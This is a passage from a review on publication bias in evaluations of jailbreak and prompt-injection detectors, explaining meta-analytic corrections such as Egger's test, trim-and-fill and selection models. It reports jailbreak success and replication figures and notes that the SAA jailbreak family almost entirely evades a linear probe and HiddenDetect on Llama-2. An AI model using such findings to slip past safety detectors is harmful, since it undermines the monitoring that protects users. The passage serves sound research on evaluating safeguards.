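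A detector's failure to catch a new attack is a favourable result for the researchers presenting that attack. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. At security conferences and journals, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.1 to 1. At general AI venues the ratio was 1.1 to 1, and three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had slightly more defence than attack papers.

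These counts cover all of AI security, including image recognition and privacy. They include only published papers that a reviewer of the field later cited, so they can't show how many weak defences are missing. Some of the imbalance comes from the choice of reviews, since the most lopsided ones were about a particular kind of attack. But the difference between venues suggests that researchers' incentives depend partly on where they hope to publish.

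Published attack research and developers' own reports can distort the record in opposite directions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, notes that successful attacks attract publication, while failed attacks and failed replications may never appear. Developers' reports can emphasize the defences they tested and omit attacks they didn't run or results that are hard to disclose. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that neither kind of document is an "unbiased census". They argue this from incentives, in a discussion of their survey's limitations, and don't estimate how much is missing on either side.

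A made-up example shows why the two distortions don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose ten groups each try a different attack on the same detector. Their success rates are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 75%, an average of 30%. The three groups with the highest rates write attack papers, the three with the lowest write papers praising the detector, and the other four write nothing.

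| Papers a reader finds | Average share of attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Three attack papers | 53% |
| Three detector papers | 10% |
| All six | 32% |
| Three attack papers and only the detector paper with 10% | 43% |
| All ten results, if published | 30% |

The average of all six papers is nearly right only because each side published the same number of papers, and a reader cannot tell whether the numbers are equal.

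Success rates can also overstate the danger of an attack, because jailbreaks often make a model's answers less useful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found this effect on questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics.

There is some replication evidence for attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and rerun them in settings close to the original ones. On average, the success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, although individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. If luck had inflated most of the published rates, the average should have fallen. But the system gave an attack a second try only if its success rate was more than 10 points below the published one, which tends to raise the average. The reruns also used the original benchmarks, so an attack that happened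 to suit the test prompts would do well again.

### What is known about missing detector results

Directly measuring the share of detector evaluations that go unpublished would require a list of evaluations compiled before their results were known, and a count of how many were later published. Medicine has clinical trial registries for this purpose, but detector research has no equivalent. Statisticians can try to infer missing studies from the pattern of published ones, but this requires a set of comparable results.

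One could also compare detector papers that conferences accepted with preprints that were never accepted. If the accepted papers reported higher scores for similar work, reviewers would probably be favouring good results. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for detectors. It would also miss detectors that nobody wrote up. Even though preprints avoid peer review, authors still decide which results are worth writing about.

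Researchers do publish negative results. Fomin reported seven remedies that failed to close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and Abbasi and colleagues reported that five of their own detectors performed near chance on a second benchmark. In both cases, the failure supported a broader point about how researchers test detectors. It is harder to build a paper around a detector that performed slightly worse than an older one and from which its developers learned nothing general.

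Other unfavourable results come from people testing detectors they did not build, as Young and Liu did. These studies partly make up for the results that developers do not publish. However, outside testers could also publish selectively, because a study in which ten guardrails all held up on new prompts would attract less attention than one in which the best guardrail lost 57 points. Their published results could therefore make detectors look weaker than they are.

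Ulurmak and Kurban looked for public safety results on ten hand-picked language models, rather than on detectors. Seven models had a reported success rate for attackers who get one attempt, but only two had a reported rate for attackers who get 100 attempts, which is a much harder test for a model to pass. Developers may have withheld poor results, or they may never have run the longer test.

Some evaluations stay private for reasons unrelated to their scores. In autumn 2024, participants in a US government exercise attacked AI systems to find weaknesses and wrote a report on the results. One participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never came out. The reason was reportedly political, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the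 agency involved, declined to comment.

Results also go unpublished for security reasons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives the public aggregate results, such as a rise in unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7% when testers used jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, restricts the more detailed evidence to authorized reviewers and researchers because it can't take back information that might help attackers. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes publication bias harder to study, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

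### AUROC values in medical research

The best evidence of selection in published classifier scores comes from medicine. White and colleagues (2023) studied clinical prediction models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of dying after admission to intensive care. Researchers often judge these models by AUROC. On one published scale, values from 0.7 to 0.8 are acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 excellent, and above 0.9 outstanding.

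The cut-offs have no scientific basis, but they give a team whose model scores 0.79 a reason to try another analysis. If many teams do this, or publish only the models that pass, the published scores should include too few just below each cut-off and too many just above it.

White and colleagues ran a program over more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a large database of medical research, and found at least one AUROC in 96,986 of them. After excluding the limits of confidence intervals, they had about 214,000 values. They counted how many fell into each 0.01-wide range, fitted a smooth curve to the counts, and looked for places where the counts departed from the curve.

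Many more AUROC values fell just above 0.7 than the smooth curve predicted. There were also too few just below 0.8 and too many just above 0.8 and 0.9. In total, thousands of values were not where the curve predicted. The pattern remained when White and colleagues kept only the highest AUROC from each abstract.

The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results and doesn't choose papers for their novelty. White and colleagues take this as some evidence that authors, not journals, cause the pattern. They could do this by reanalysing their data or by never submitting a model that scored 0.79, and the *PLOS ONE* results can't distinguish between the two. White and colleagues also cite a survey in which 48% of US statisticians said someone had asked them to stress only the significant findings.

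The study doesn't show how much the typical AUROC is inflated. A team that raises its model's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.81 contributes to the jump at 0.8, but the test would probably miss an increase from 0.82 to 0.88 because it doesn't cross a cut-off. Nobody knows what the distribution would look like without selection, so White and colleagues had to assume it would be smooth. Their program read only abstracts and made some mistakes, although in a manual check it was correct for 98% of the 108 abstracts with AUROCs.

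The same test could miss selection in detector research even if it were common. Detector developers usually try to beat the previous best score, which differs between benchmarks and rises over time, so there is no fixed value where an excess of results should appear. It would be better to collect the margins between new detectors and their strongest competitors, then look for too many narrow wins and too few narrow losses. That would require many papers with comparable tests.

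### Spin in medical prediction studies

Two reviews measured spin and poor reporting in studies that used machine learning to build clinical prediction models. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, by Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, covers 152 studies from 2018 and 2019. The other, by Dhiman and colleagues, covers 62 cancer studies from 2019. In the table below, external validation means testing a model on data from a different source.

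| Problem | Review | Studies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reports how well the model separates patients, but no margin of error | Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| Abstract recommends daily use without any external validation | Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Main text recommends clinical use without any external validation | Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 74 of 133 (56%) |
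| Overly strong or leading words | Dhiman and colleagues | 35 of 62 (56%) |
| Results don't match the analyses described in the methods | Dhiman and colleagues | 15 of 62 (24%) |

The denominators vary because not every study reported the relevant result or made a recommendation. The 95% figure covers only the 21 abstracts that recommended daily use, not all 152 studies. The reviews are not fully independent checks on each other, because they share several authors and deciding whether a word is too strong takes judgment.

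Of the 62 cancer studies that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed, 15 reported results that didn't match their methods. Thirteen of these had added analyses, and two had left out models they planned to build. Two is a minimum, because none of the 62 studies had an available protocol and the reviewers could spot a missing model only if the paper itself had mentioned it. They would not have detected omissions by a team that tried 20 models and described only one.

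Dhiman and colleagues also found 32 studies in which researchers compared their own models in the discussion, although none had listed this as an aim or calculated how much data they would need to detect a difference. In 20 of these studies, they named a better model without explicitly comparing it with the others. Readers could easily mistake a difference due to chance for a real one.

*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, from October 2026, argues that the very high accuracy often reported for appendicitis models reflects weak methods more than readiness for use. But the review covers only studies its authors selected, so it can't show how common the problem is.

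None of these rates can be applied directly to detectors. Many detectors and benchmarks are public, while patient records usually are not, so others can more easily retest a published detector and find an inflated score. This doesn't help them find a detector that its developers never released.

### Private testing on a chat-model leaderboard

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that developers test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. They studied chat models on Chatbot Arena, not safety classifiers. Users of the site enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site calculates each model's rating from the votes. Developers could enter unreleased versions under anonymous labels, see the ratings privately, and decide which version to release.

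Singh and colleagues collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's appeared shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' final ratings, so they couldn't measure how much Meta or Google had gained.

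*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of how much a developer might gain by publishing only its best result. The researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models on the LMArena leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can benefit from noise by choosing which rating to publish after seeing both. Publishing only the higher rating would put the developer 8.5 points above the average of the two copies without a better model.

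LMArena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how much a developer can gain from many private tests. Singh and colleagues' summary reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but their main text reports about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model and would last. The technical response *Feedback on Figure 7* simulated identical submissions, where any gain is luck. It also objects that the size of the gain in Singh and colleagues' simulation depends entirely on how much variation they chose to include. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because several of the paper's authors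 work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own service.

Arena's April 2026 policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. If a developer releases one of those versions, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A version chosen for its high rating may have scored well partly by luck, and the new votes remove that effect, much as fresh prompts would for a detector. The other versions' ratings remain private.

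Detector benchmarks often provide less protection against selective reporting. Many are fixed datasets that anyone can download, so a team can test 27 versions on its own computers without leaving a record outsiders could find. The winning score also stays the same unless somebody tests the detector on new prompts.

### OpenAI's less flattering results

Some developers do publish results that make their systems look weaker. Anthropic disclosed that the second stage of its tool-call classifier let more dangerous actions through. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report on its two classifiers that read a written policy, includes several tests in which these classifiers did not get the top score.

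| Model | Accuracy on OpenAI's internal test | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, used inside OpenAI | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

On the internal test, a model gets credit for a text only if it labels it correctly under every policy it was given. The larger of the two new classifiers scored 5.9 points below Safety Reasoner on that test, and on ToxicChat both scored below Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI could have published only the results from the 2022 moderation set, where its new classifiers had the highest scores, though their lead of 0.1 points over Safety Reasoner was not statistically significant.

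These disclosures probably hurt OpenAI less than losing to a competitor would have, because the models that beat its two downloadable classifiers are also its own. The comparison includes no classifier from another company, so it can't show how the two would have ranked against their main alternatives.

OpenAI also says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. This is useful to a buyer with enough labelled data, but OpenAI gives no scores for such a classifier, so the buyer can't tell how much better it would be.

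## How do meta-analyses test and correct for missing results?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into a pooled estimate, usually a weighted average. Researchers can test whether small studies report better results than large ones, which may be a sign of publication bias. They can also calculate how far the average would fall assuming that a given share of studies were never published, but they cannot recover the missing results. Most of the methods were designed for medical tests or treatments, and several fail for detector studies, largely because so many detector studies use the same benchmarks.

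### Pooling recall and false-positive rates

Meta-analysts usually convert recall to the logit scale, ln(recall / (1 − recall)), which has no upper or lower limit. The sampling variance of a result on this scale is 1/caught + 1/missed. In the simplest approach, each study's weight is one divided by its variance:

pooled estimate = Σ(weight × result) / Σ(weight)

*An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) describes two meta-analytic models. The fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true value. The random-effects model assumes that the true values differ between studies, with variance τ², and weights each study by 1 / (sampling variance + τ²).

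Suppose one study's detector catches 90 of 100 hostile prompts and another's catches 700 of 1,000. The fixed-effect model gives the small study 4% of the weight, and the pooled recall is 71%. If τ² is 0.5, the random-effects model gives the small study 45% of the weight, and the pooled recall is 81%. The random-effects model is usually more realistic for detectors, but its pooled estimate is more easily biased if small studies are published only when their results are good.

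Pooling recall alone does not account for the threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) gives results for Meta's PromptGuard detector at three thresholds. The last column adds the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the detector flags a hostile prompt divided by the odds that it flags a harmless one.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% | 9.9 |
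| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% | 11.2 |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% | 14.1 |

If three papers each reported one of these rows, a reader could mistake a difference in thresholds for a difference in detectors. Recall and the false-positive rate rise and fall together as the threshold changes, so a meta-analysis should model them jointly.

*A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for publication bias on the summary ROC* (Zhou, Huang and Hattori, 2021) starts from the standard model, which represents each study by the logits of its recall and its specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). Across studies, these pairs follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances τ₁² and τ₂², and covariance τ₁₂. Each study adds its own sampling error. The covariance is usually negative because a stricter threshold lowers recall and raises specificity.

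The fitted model gives a summary ROC curve, which estimates the recall to expect at any false-positive rate x:

recall at x = logit⁻¹[μ₁ − (τ₁₂/τ₂²) × (logit(x) + μ₂)]

For example, suppose the average study has 80% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, and τ₁₂/τ₂² is −0.5. The curve then predicts 64% recall at a 1% false-positive rate and 85% at 10%. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, as AUROC does for a single detector.

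### Funnel plots and Deeks' test

A funnel plot has one point per study, with the result on one axis and the study's precision on the other. Large studies should cluster near the true value and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If small studies with poor results stay unpublished, one side of the wide end will be sparse.

Results from small studies can scatter very widely. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) trained one classifier to distinguish people with depression from healthy people using brain scans. Its average accuracy was 61%. When they tested it on random groups of 20 people, accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% and was 70% or higher in 30% of the groups. With groups of 100, the range was 51% to 79%, and only 13% of the groups reached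 70%. If researchers published only results of 70% or more, most of the small studies would go unpublished, and the published ones would make the classifier look much better than it is.

Egger's test puts a number on the asymmetry. It fits a line that relates each study's result to its standard error:

result = a + b × standard error

A slope b that differs clearly from zero means that imprecise studies report systematically different results. The test doesn't suit detectors well, because the standard error of the log odds ratio depends on the result itself:

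standard error = √(1/caught + 1/missed + 1/false alarms + 1/correct passes)

A good detector makes few errors, so two of these fractions are large. With 100 hostile and 100 harmless prompts, the standard error is 0.35 for a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, but 0.65 for one with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Studies of better detectors therefore look less precise even when every study is the same size.

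Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005) proposed a test that avoids this problem by replacing the standard error with a measure of sample size. For detectors, the effective sample size (ESS) would be

ESS = 4 × hostile × harmless / (hostile + harmless)

It equals the total number of prompts when half are hostile, and is smaller when the classes are unbalanced. A set of 100 hostile and 900 harmless prompts has an ESS of 360. The test then fits

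ln(diagnostic odds ratio) = a + b / √ESS

and gives each study a weight equal to its ESS. A positive slope means that smaller studies report better results.

A medical dataset shows what goes into the test. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for addressing publication bias in meta-analysis*, list the counts from 27 studies of CD64, a blood marker for bacterial infection. Here are the largest study and a smaller one:

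| Patients with infection | Patients without | ESS | 1/√ESS | ln(diagnostic odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | 206 | 546 | 0.043 | 1.26 |
| 56 | 53 | 109 | 0.096 | 4.93 |

The smaller study found a much better test. Two studies prove nothing, but the regression looks for the same pattern in all 27.

A significant slope doesn't prove that studies are missing, because differences in test difficulty could also produce one. Small detector studies might use easier attacks, or a team might write a small test set by hand to suit its own detector. A non-significant slope is only weak evidence that no studies are missing, because the test often misses publication bias when studies use different thresholds. Zhou and colleagues add that the test can't show how much publication bias changes the summary ROC curve.

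### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill tries to estimate the number of missing studies and fill in their results. It assumes that a complete funnel would be symmetrical. The analyst ranks the n studies by their distance from the pooled estimate, adds up the ranks of those above it to get T, and calculates

missing studies = (4T − n(n + 1)) / (2n − 1)

Suppose six of ten studies lie above the pooled estimate, with ranks 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 2. These ranks sum to T = 41, so the formula gives (164 − 110)/19 = 2.8, or about three missing studies. In a symmetrical funnel, T would be about 27.5 and the formula would give about zero.

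The analyst removes the three highest results, recalculates the pooled estimate, and ranks all ten studies again around the new center. The analyst repeats these steps until the number of missing studies stops changing, then puts the removed studies back and adds a mirror image of each on the other side of the center. If the center is 1.5, a study at 3.5 is matched with an invented study at −0.5. The corrected estimate is the average of the real and invented results.

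Trim-and-fill uses one number per study, so a detector study's recall and specificity must first be combined into a single measure, such as the log odds ratio. In simulations by Bürkner and Doebler (2014), described by Zhou and colleagues, trim-and-fill with the log odds ratio detected publication bias better than the other methods tested, but it often missed the bias when there were few studies. A later version fills in recall and specificity together. Hu and colleagues question it because nobody knows whether a funnel plot with no missing studies should be symmetrical in two dimensions.

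### Two methods, two answers

Egger's test and trim-and-fill can disagree about the same studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) applied both to experiments in which people worked with generative AI. Its system uses AI agents to find papers, extract results and update the meta-analysis as new studies appear. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations.

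Smaller experiments showed larger gains (Egger's test, p < 0.001). Trim-and-fill added no studies, so the average stayed at 0.53. A separate comparison set people using AI against either people or AI alone, whichever did better. For that comparison, Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.098) and trim-and-fill again added no studies.

The methods can give different results because they use different features of the funnel plot. Egger's test checks for a trend across all the studies, and with 1,955 results it can detect a weak one. Trim-and-fill relies on the most extreme results being mostly on one side. If true effects vary widely, both large and small studies can have extreme results in either direction, which may hide a gap among the small ones. In *AutoAnalysis*, sampling error explained only about 7% of the variation between results.

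*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same combination, with a significant Egger's test (p = 0.018) and no studies added by trim-and-fill. It concludes that the risk of publication bias is low and attributes the significant test to having few, very different studies. Vaccaro and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the lack of added studies can't fully resolve the concern about publication bias, which is the safer reading. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so any preference among journals for positive results would affect their data directly.

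### Selection models

A selection model starts from an assumption about how a study's results affect its chance of publication. Zhou and colleagues designed one for summary ROC curves. An analyst using it assumes that a certain share of studies is missing, rather than estimating that share, and works out what the curve would look like in that case.

1. **Choose the share of studies that were published, p.** With 33 published studies and p = 0.4, there would be 33/0.4 − 33, or about 50, unpublished ones.
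2. **Choose the result that affects publication.** This can be recall, specificity or a combination. If both count equally, the model uses the log odds ratio divided by its standard error, which is called t.
3. **Link that result to the chance of publication.** The formula is Φ(α + βt), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a study with t = 1 would have a 31% chance of publication, and one with t = 4 would have an 84% chance.
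4. **Fit everything together.** A program re-estimates the average recall and specificity, their variation between studies, and β. It must choose α so that the overall share published equals p.
5. **Redraw the summary ROC curve and repeat** with other values of p and other publication rules.

Step 4 maximizes this quantity, the log-likelihood of the results given that the studies were published:

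Σ ln f(result) + Σ ln a(t) − Σ ln b

The first term is the ordinary model without publication bias. In the second, a(t) is the chance that a study with the observed result is published. In the third, b is the chance that a study of that size is published, averaged over all the results it could have had. Together, the last two terms account for the overrepresentation of studies with good results.

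To illustrate the method, Zhou and colleagues reanalyzed 33 studies of a laboratory test for bloodstream infections caused by catheters. The area under the summary curve was 0.874 assuming no missing studies (p = 1) and 0.786 with p = 0.4. They also estimated from the data how much recall and specificity affected publication, and the two weights were nearly equal. When they assumed that only recall affected publication, the corrected recall fell but the false-positive rate barely changed.

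The test still did better than chance under all four publication rules, even with p = 0.3, or 77 unpublished studies. But beating chance is a weak standard for a detector. A buyer would want to know how many unpublished studies it would take to make the detector look no better than a cheaper alternative.

In simulations where about 70% of studies were published, the method reduced the bias to under 5% if publication depended on recall or the odds ratio and the analyst assumed the right rule for publication. Estimates remained biased when the analyst assumed the wrong rule. Analysts can't tell from published studies alone which rule is right, so Zhou and colleagues recommend trying several.

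#### The exact version

The 2021 method works poorly when a study records no errors of one kind. One of the 27 CD64 studies had 35 correct positives, 2 missed infections, 10 correct negatives and no false positives, so calculating its odds ratio requires dividing by zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to every count, which gives an odds ratio of 298. Adding 0.1 instead would give 1,688, so the result depends largely on an arbitrary choice.

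Hu and colleagues replaced the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities, which can handle 0 false positives out of 10 directly. They still added 0.5 when calculating t for the publication rule, but not when estimating accuracy. The area under the summary curve was 0.925 assuming no studies were missing. With p = 0.2, which implies 108 unpublished studies, the area was about 0.1 lower if both recall and specificity affected publication, and changed little if only one did.

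In their simulations, which had only 10 to 30 patients with the disease per study, the exact version was less biased than the 2021 version. Detector studies would often need the exact version, because a recall of 100% has no finite logit without a correction. For example, five of the 14 guardrails that Harsh and colleagues tested caught all 154 StrongREJECT prompts.

### A learning curve with a publication threshold

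In several medical fields, larger machine-learning studies report lower accuracy, even though more training data should make a classifier better, or at least no worse. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) try to recover the true learning curve from such results.

They assume that the accuracy a team measures with n cases is

A − B/n^r + ζ/√n + noise

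A is the accuracy classifiers would approach with unlimited data, and B/n^r is the shortfall from limited data. ζ/√n is the inflation from overfitting, such as reusing a test set while improving the model. The noise has a standard deviation of c/√n. A team publishes only if its measured accuracy is above a threshold, which is lower for larger studies.

Selection then raises the average published accuracy by

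(c/√n) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where z is the distance from the average measured accuracy to the threshold, in standard deviations, and φ is the height of the normal curve at z. The table below uses parameter values from one of their simulations (A = 0.78, B = 1.24, r = 0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.5) with two thresholds chosen for illustration.

| | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 74.3% | 77.3% |
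| Average measured accuracy, with overfitting | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Publication threshold | 80% | 76% |
| Average published accuracy | 83.6% | 78.9% |

True accuracy rises by 3 points, but published accuracy falls by almost 5, so an ordinary regression on the published results would wrongly show a decline.

Saidi and colleagues reverse the process with truncated regression, a method for data in which everything below some cutoff is missing. A program searches for the curve, overfitting and noise that best reproduce the average and spread of the published accuracies. It estimates the cutoff from the lowest accuracies published at similar sample sizes. In simulations, the estimated curves were close to the true ones.

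Real studies provide no true curve to check against, so Saidi and colleagues compared three of their estimates with large studies that came out after the meta-analyses. All three estimates concern classifiers that use brain scans to tell patients from healthy people.

| Condition | Corrected limit (95% interval) | Later study's accuracy | Later study's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84–0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
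| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70–0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

The first two later results fall within the intervals, although the intervals are 11 or 12 points wide. The autism result is 12 points below the corrected estimate and well outside its interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the later autism classifier could be improved, but the correction may equally have removed too little of the bias. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, and if a low result is always blamed on the later study, no result could show that the correction was too weak.

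The method would also need changes for detectors because it uses one sample size for both training and testing. A team can train a detector on 100,000 prompts and test it on 200. Flint and colleagues varied the two sizes separately and found that small test sets, not small training sets, caused the very high accuracies. A version for detectors should therefore use the training size for the learning curve and the test size for noise and overfitting.

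### Detector studies that share a benchmark

Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of jailbreak or prompt-injection detectors. If someone tried, shared benchmarks would be one of the first problems.

Suppose five papers test different detectors on the same benchmark of 100 hostile and 100 harmless prompts, and that no results are missing.

| Recall | False-positive rate | ln(diagnostic odds ratio) | Standard error | 1/√ESS |
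|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.77 | 0.35 | 0.071 |
| 85% | 15% | 3.47 | 0.40 | 0.071 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.39 | 0.47 | 0.071 |
| 92% | 8% | 4.88 | 0.52 | 0.071 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.89 | 0.65 | 0.071 |

Deeks' test can't be run because all five studies have the same effective sample size, so no line can be fitted. Egger's test wrongly suggests strong publication bias, because the odds ratio and its standard error are calculated from the same counts and rise together. Trim-and-fill can check whether the five results are symmetrical, but there is no particular reason to expect symmetry in results from real detectors.

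The selection model of Zhou and colleagues also loses information when all the studies are the same size. Differences in size help to estimate the correction because small studies show more selection than large ones. Without those differences, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption that the complete set of results would follow a bell curve.

Shared prompts also make the pooled estimate look too precise. With 100 hostile prompts and a recall of 80%, each paper's standard error is 4 points. If the five errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 4/√5 = 1.8 points. But if the benchmark happens to contain easy prompts, all five detectors benefit. With a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the standard error of the average is

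4 × √((1 + 4ρ)/5)

which is 3.6 points when ρ is 0.75. Five papers then provide about as much information as 1.25 independent ones. Even a thousand papers on that benchmark couldn't bring the standard error below about 3.5 points.

This problem already affects the nearest existing meta-analysis, which covers classifiers that detect online grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse the child. *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming* (Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled accuracy of 92% for one type of neural network and 88% for support vector machines, an older method. But 29 of the 47 studies it lists used the same dataset, PAN12, in which adults posed as children in online chats. The meta-analysis treats the samples used for each method as separate populations, which is hard to justify with so much overlap. The pooled figures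 may mainly describe performance on PAN12.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, handled reused data better. They pooled results from 3,653 classifiers that try to detect lies in text and grouped them by the 97 datasets used to test them, which prevents a thousand results on one dataset from counting as a thousand independent studies. The pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

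Correcting for missing results can't remove a flaw in the dataset itself. About a quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used the same pair of datasets, which took genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid crowdworkers. A classifier could partly rely on differences between the two groups of writers, and every study using those reviews would share the error.

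### Missing counts, different attacks and different rules for publication

Pooling recall and specificity together requires the four counts for each study, or enough information to work them out. Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues found specificity reported only once, so they left it out of their meta-analysis. A reviewer can sometimes recover the false-positive rate if a paper gives recall, precision and the number of prompts of each kind:

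false-positive rate = recall × (hostile/harmless) × (1 − precision)/precision

A detector with 90% recall and 67% precision on 100 hostile and 900 harmless prompts catches 90 hostile prompts and wrongly flags about 44 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 5%. An AUROC reported without an operating point isn't enough to recover any of these counts.

A meta-analysis of recall alone leaves out false positives, so very different results can look almost identical. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems for supervising language models, the commercial detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks and 95.6% of prompt injections. Its false-positive rate was 81.9% in the jailbreak test, where many harmless requests were written in the style of jailbreaks, but 14.4% in the injection test.

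Attacks of the same broad type also differ. With Llama-2 and a false-positive target of 5%, Tehabsim and colleagues measured these recalls:

| Detector | Average over 12 jailbreak families | SAA family |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| Linear probe | 70.5% | 0.2% |
| HiddenDetect | 48.8% | 0.0% |

GradSafe and the linear probe would look equally good in a pooled estimate based on all twelve families, but not in one where many of the papers happened to use SAA attacks, because the pooled value would depend on which attacks researchers chose to test.

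Ulurmak and Kurban did not calculate a pooled estimate in their survey because the studies used different benchmarks, threat models and judges. Such differences alone don't rule out pooling, since the random-effects model is designed for them, but the average may be of little use to anyone choosing a detector. For example, if the pooled recall were 80% and the between-study standard deviation (τ) were 1.5 on the logit scale, the middle 95% of true recalls in new settings would run from about 17% to 99%. A meta-analysis should report this range as well as the average, and should pool jailbreaks and prompt injections separately.

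A further problem is that selection models usually assume publication depends on t, which measures how clearly a detector beats chance. Almost any detector beats chance, and t rises with the size of the test set. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on 1,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, has a t of 14. One with 60% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on 10,000 prompts, with the same share of attacks, has a t of 35. The model would give the much weaker detector a higher chance of publication. A better rule would use the margin over the best earlier detector on the same prompts, because a new detector paper usually has to show that kind of improvement.

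### Methods that still help

A reviewer with many papers on a dozen or more benchmarks could use a multilevel model, which separates differences between benchmarks from differences between detectors on the same benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues used a similar model for experiments that supplied several results, and calculated standard errors that allow for shared data, such as two AI treatments compared with one control group. For detectors, the reviewer would group results by benchmark, because grouping by paper alone would ignore the fact that different papers use the same prompts. A reviewer with only one benchmark can't estimate how much results differ between benchmarks.

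Reviewers can extend such a model to test whether features of a study predict its result. Loconte and colleagues found that testing on a different dataset lowered predicted accuracy by 4.7 points compared with cross-validation. Such comparisons can be badly misleading when features occur together. Their model also predicted an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing, for studies with the least reliable labels. They warn that almost all of these studies used data found online, so the model couldn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of where the data came from.

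Selection models are still useful for checking how much the pooled estimate depends on missing studies, provided the reviewer has the counts, allows for shared prompts and uses a publication rule that suits detectors. No published method seems to meet all three conditions, so reviewers would have to adapt one. Deeks' test could add some information where test sets differ widely in size and few papers use the same one, but a non-significant result shouldn't count as evidence that nothing is missing.

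For five papers on one benchmark, simple arithmetic is more transparent than a complicated correction. If their average recall is 85% and a reviewer assumes that five unpublished detectors averaged 70%, the average for all ten is 77.5%. If the reviewer assumes 80% instead, it is 82.5%. Both assumptions are guesses, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

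## Which model's result should a review take from each study?

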